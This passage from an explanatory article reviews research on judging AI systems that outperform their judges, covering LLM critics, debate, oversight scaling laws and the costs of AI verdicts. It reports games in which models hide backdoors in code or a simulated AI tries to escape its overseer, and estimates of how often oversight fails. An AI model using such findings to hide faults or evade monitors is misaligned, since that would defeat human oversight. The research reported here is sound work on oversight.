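It also cannot decide which of two correct proofs is better. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) describes two proofs of VP ≠ VNP that share some ideas but differ at key points. A judge would still have to decide which one offers mathematicians more insight.

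### Critiques

A critic can make judging easier by pointing to a possible mistake, which the judge then only has to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to critique code. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so the researchers knew what a good critic should find.

Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, reviewed the code without help. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, but the critic found many more of the planted faults than they did. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critic's review to a human one in 63% of cases.

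The critic also reported faults that didn't exist. It was better than the human contractors at finding faults, but contractors who started from its comments found about as many real faults as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

The experiment is weaker evidence about candidates far above human level. People had planted or already noticed the known faults, so people could understand all of them. The experiment also measured how many faults reviewers found, not how well their verdicts ranked different models. If a critic spots one candidate's mistakes more easily than another's, it could make the ranking less accurate even if it improves each review.

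### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. A dishonest argument can fool a judge who hears only one side, but the opposing model has an incentive to expose it.

A 2024 study by Akbir Khan and others used questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. The judges' accuracy rose substantially:

| Judge | Accuracy without the story or a debate | Accuracy after a debate |
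|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 88% |

These judges could understand the text but didn't have it, so a debater could help by quoting the relevant passage. Zachary Kenton and others found in the same year that debate beat direct answers when only the debaters had the text, but that results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. The second situation is closer to that of a judge who sees all of a stronger candidate's work but can't follow it.

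### Rating the overseers as well

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and opponent grows. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to judge or catch an opponent. From the wins and losses, they gave each model two Elo ratings, one as overseer and one as opponent. They compared both ratings with the model's Arena score, which they used as a rough measure of general ability.

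In their model, a game rating stays flat until a player is capable enough to play at all. It then rises in a straight line with general ability and levels off once the player can't improve. They tested this on a game in which players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Once AI models had found the winning strategy, further gains in general ability made no difference.

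The effect of general ability differed between games. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. When one model hid a fault in a program and another looked for it, general ability helped the model hiding the fault more than the one looking for it. This was mainly because stronger models more often produced a working fault, not because their working faults were harder to spot.

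From the fitted lines, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points above the overseer in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help other players find a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
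| Wargames | Prevent a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge does barely better in debate than it would by guessing. Guessing would succeed in half of the debates but almost never in the other games, so debate's higher figure doesn't mean that it works better.

The estimates already allow for splitting the gap into steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. This resembles a ladder of chess opponents, but random errors partly cancel along the ladder, whereas the chain of checks fails if any link fails. If each of ten independent links has a 95% chance of holding, the whole chain has only about a 60% chance.

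These figures are rough. Arena scores partly reflect taste, the games are simple, and the researchers had to tell the models to deceive. But the method would be useful to anyone who ranks AI systems because it measures how quickly a judge's performance falls as candidates improve.

### What to try first, and what it costs

The evidence supports first using contest outcomes, computer-checked results, and questions whose answers are known by construction. The next best option is true labels, supplemented by the judge's verdicts when there are too few labels, and using verdicts alone is the last resort. Critiques and debate are worth adding if the tester has shown on known cases that they improve the judge's accuracy.

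| Method | Main cost | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Games and computer-checked tasks | Designing the tasks and running the candidates, from hundreds of dollars per attempt to millions for the hardest problems | An order above any judge's level, for that kind of task |
| True labels plus AI verdicts | Expert time, perhaps 50 minutes per program | Order and accuracy, up to the experts' own level |
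| Verdicts with critiques or debate | Running the helpers, plus tests on known errors | An order only as far as the tests apply |
| AI verdicts alone | $0.25 to $4.16 per 1,000 | A rough order of candidates that are far apart |

Telling close candidates apart takes many true labels. Suppose one candidate writes a correct program 92% of the time and another 90%, with independent errors. Detecting the difference reliably takes about 3,200 tasks, so experts would have to check 6,400 programs. At 50 minutes each, that is more than 5,300 hours of work. An AI judge that made every label twice as informative would still leave about 2,700 hours.

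The prices for AI verdicts come from *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026). Its AI judges scored only 0.08 to 0.17 for agreement with Arena's voters, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers judged 200 of the comparisons themselves and reached only about 0.2, so a large part of the disagreement comes from the voters' differing tastes.

Many weak verdicts can still produce a useful ranking. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) ranked 55 models with eight AI judges and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with the human ranking. The estimated distances between models were less accurate, with average errors of 28 to 63 rating points, because the judges exaggerated the gaps between strong and weak models. Counting a narrow preference as less than a full win reduced the average error to 17.9 points. The order was less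 certain among the strongest models. Lushtaku and colleagues found correlations of 0.48 to 0.78 among the 20 models with the most votes in a newer and stronger group, though from only 100 prompts.

Verdicts are cheap enough that a tester can average out a judge's random mistakes, but averaging doesn't remove bias. If a judge picks the correct answer in 51.7% of discriminative pairs, the better of the two earlier candidates, which were right 90% and 70% of the time, would win 50.3% of the comparisons. Detecting that lead would take about 170,000 verdicts and cost between about $40 and $710.
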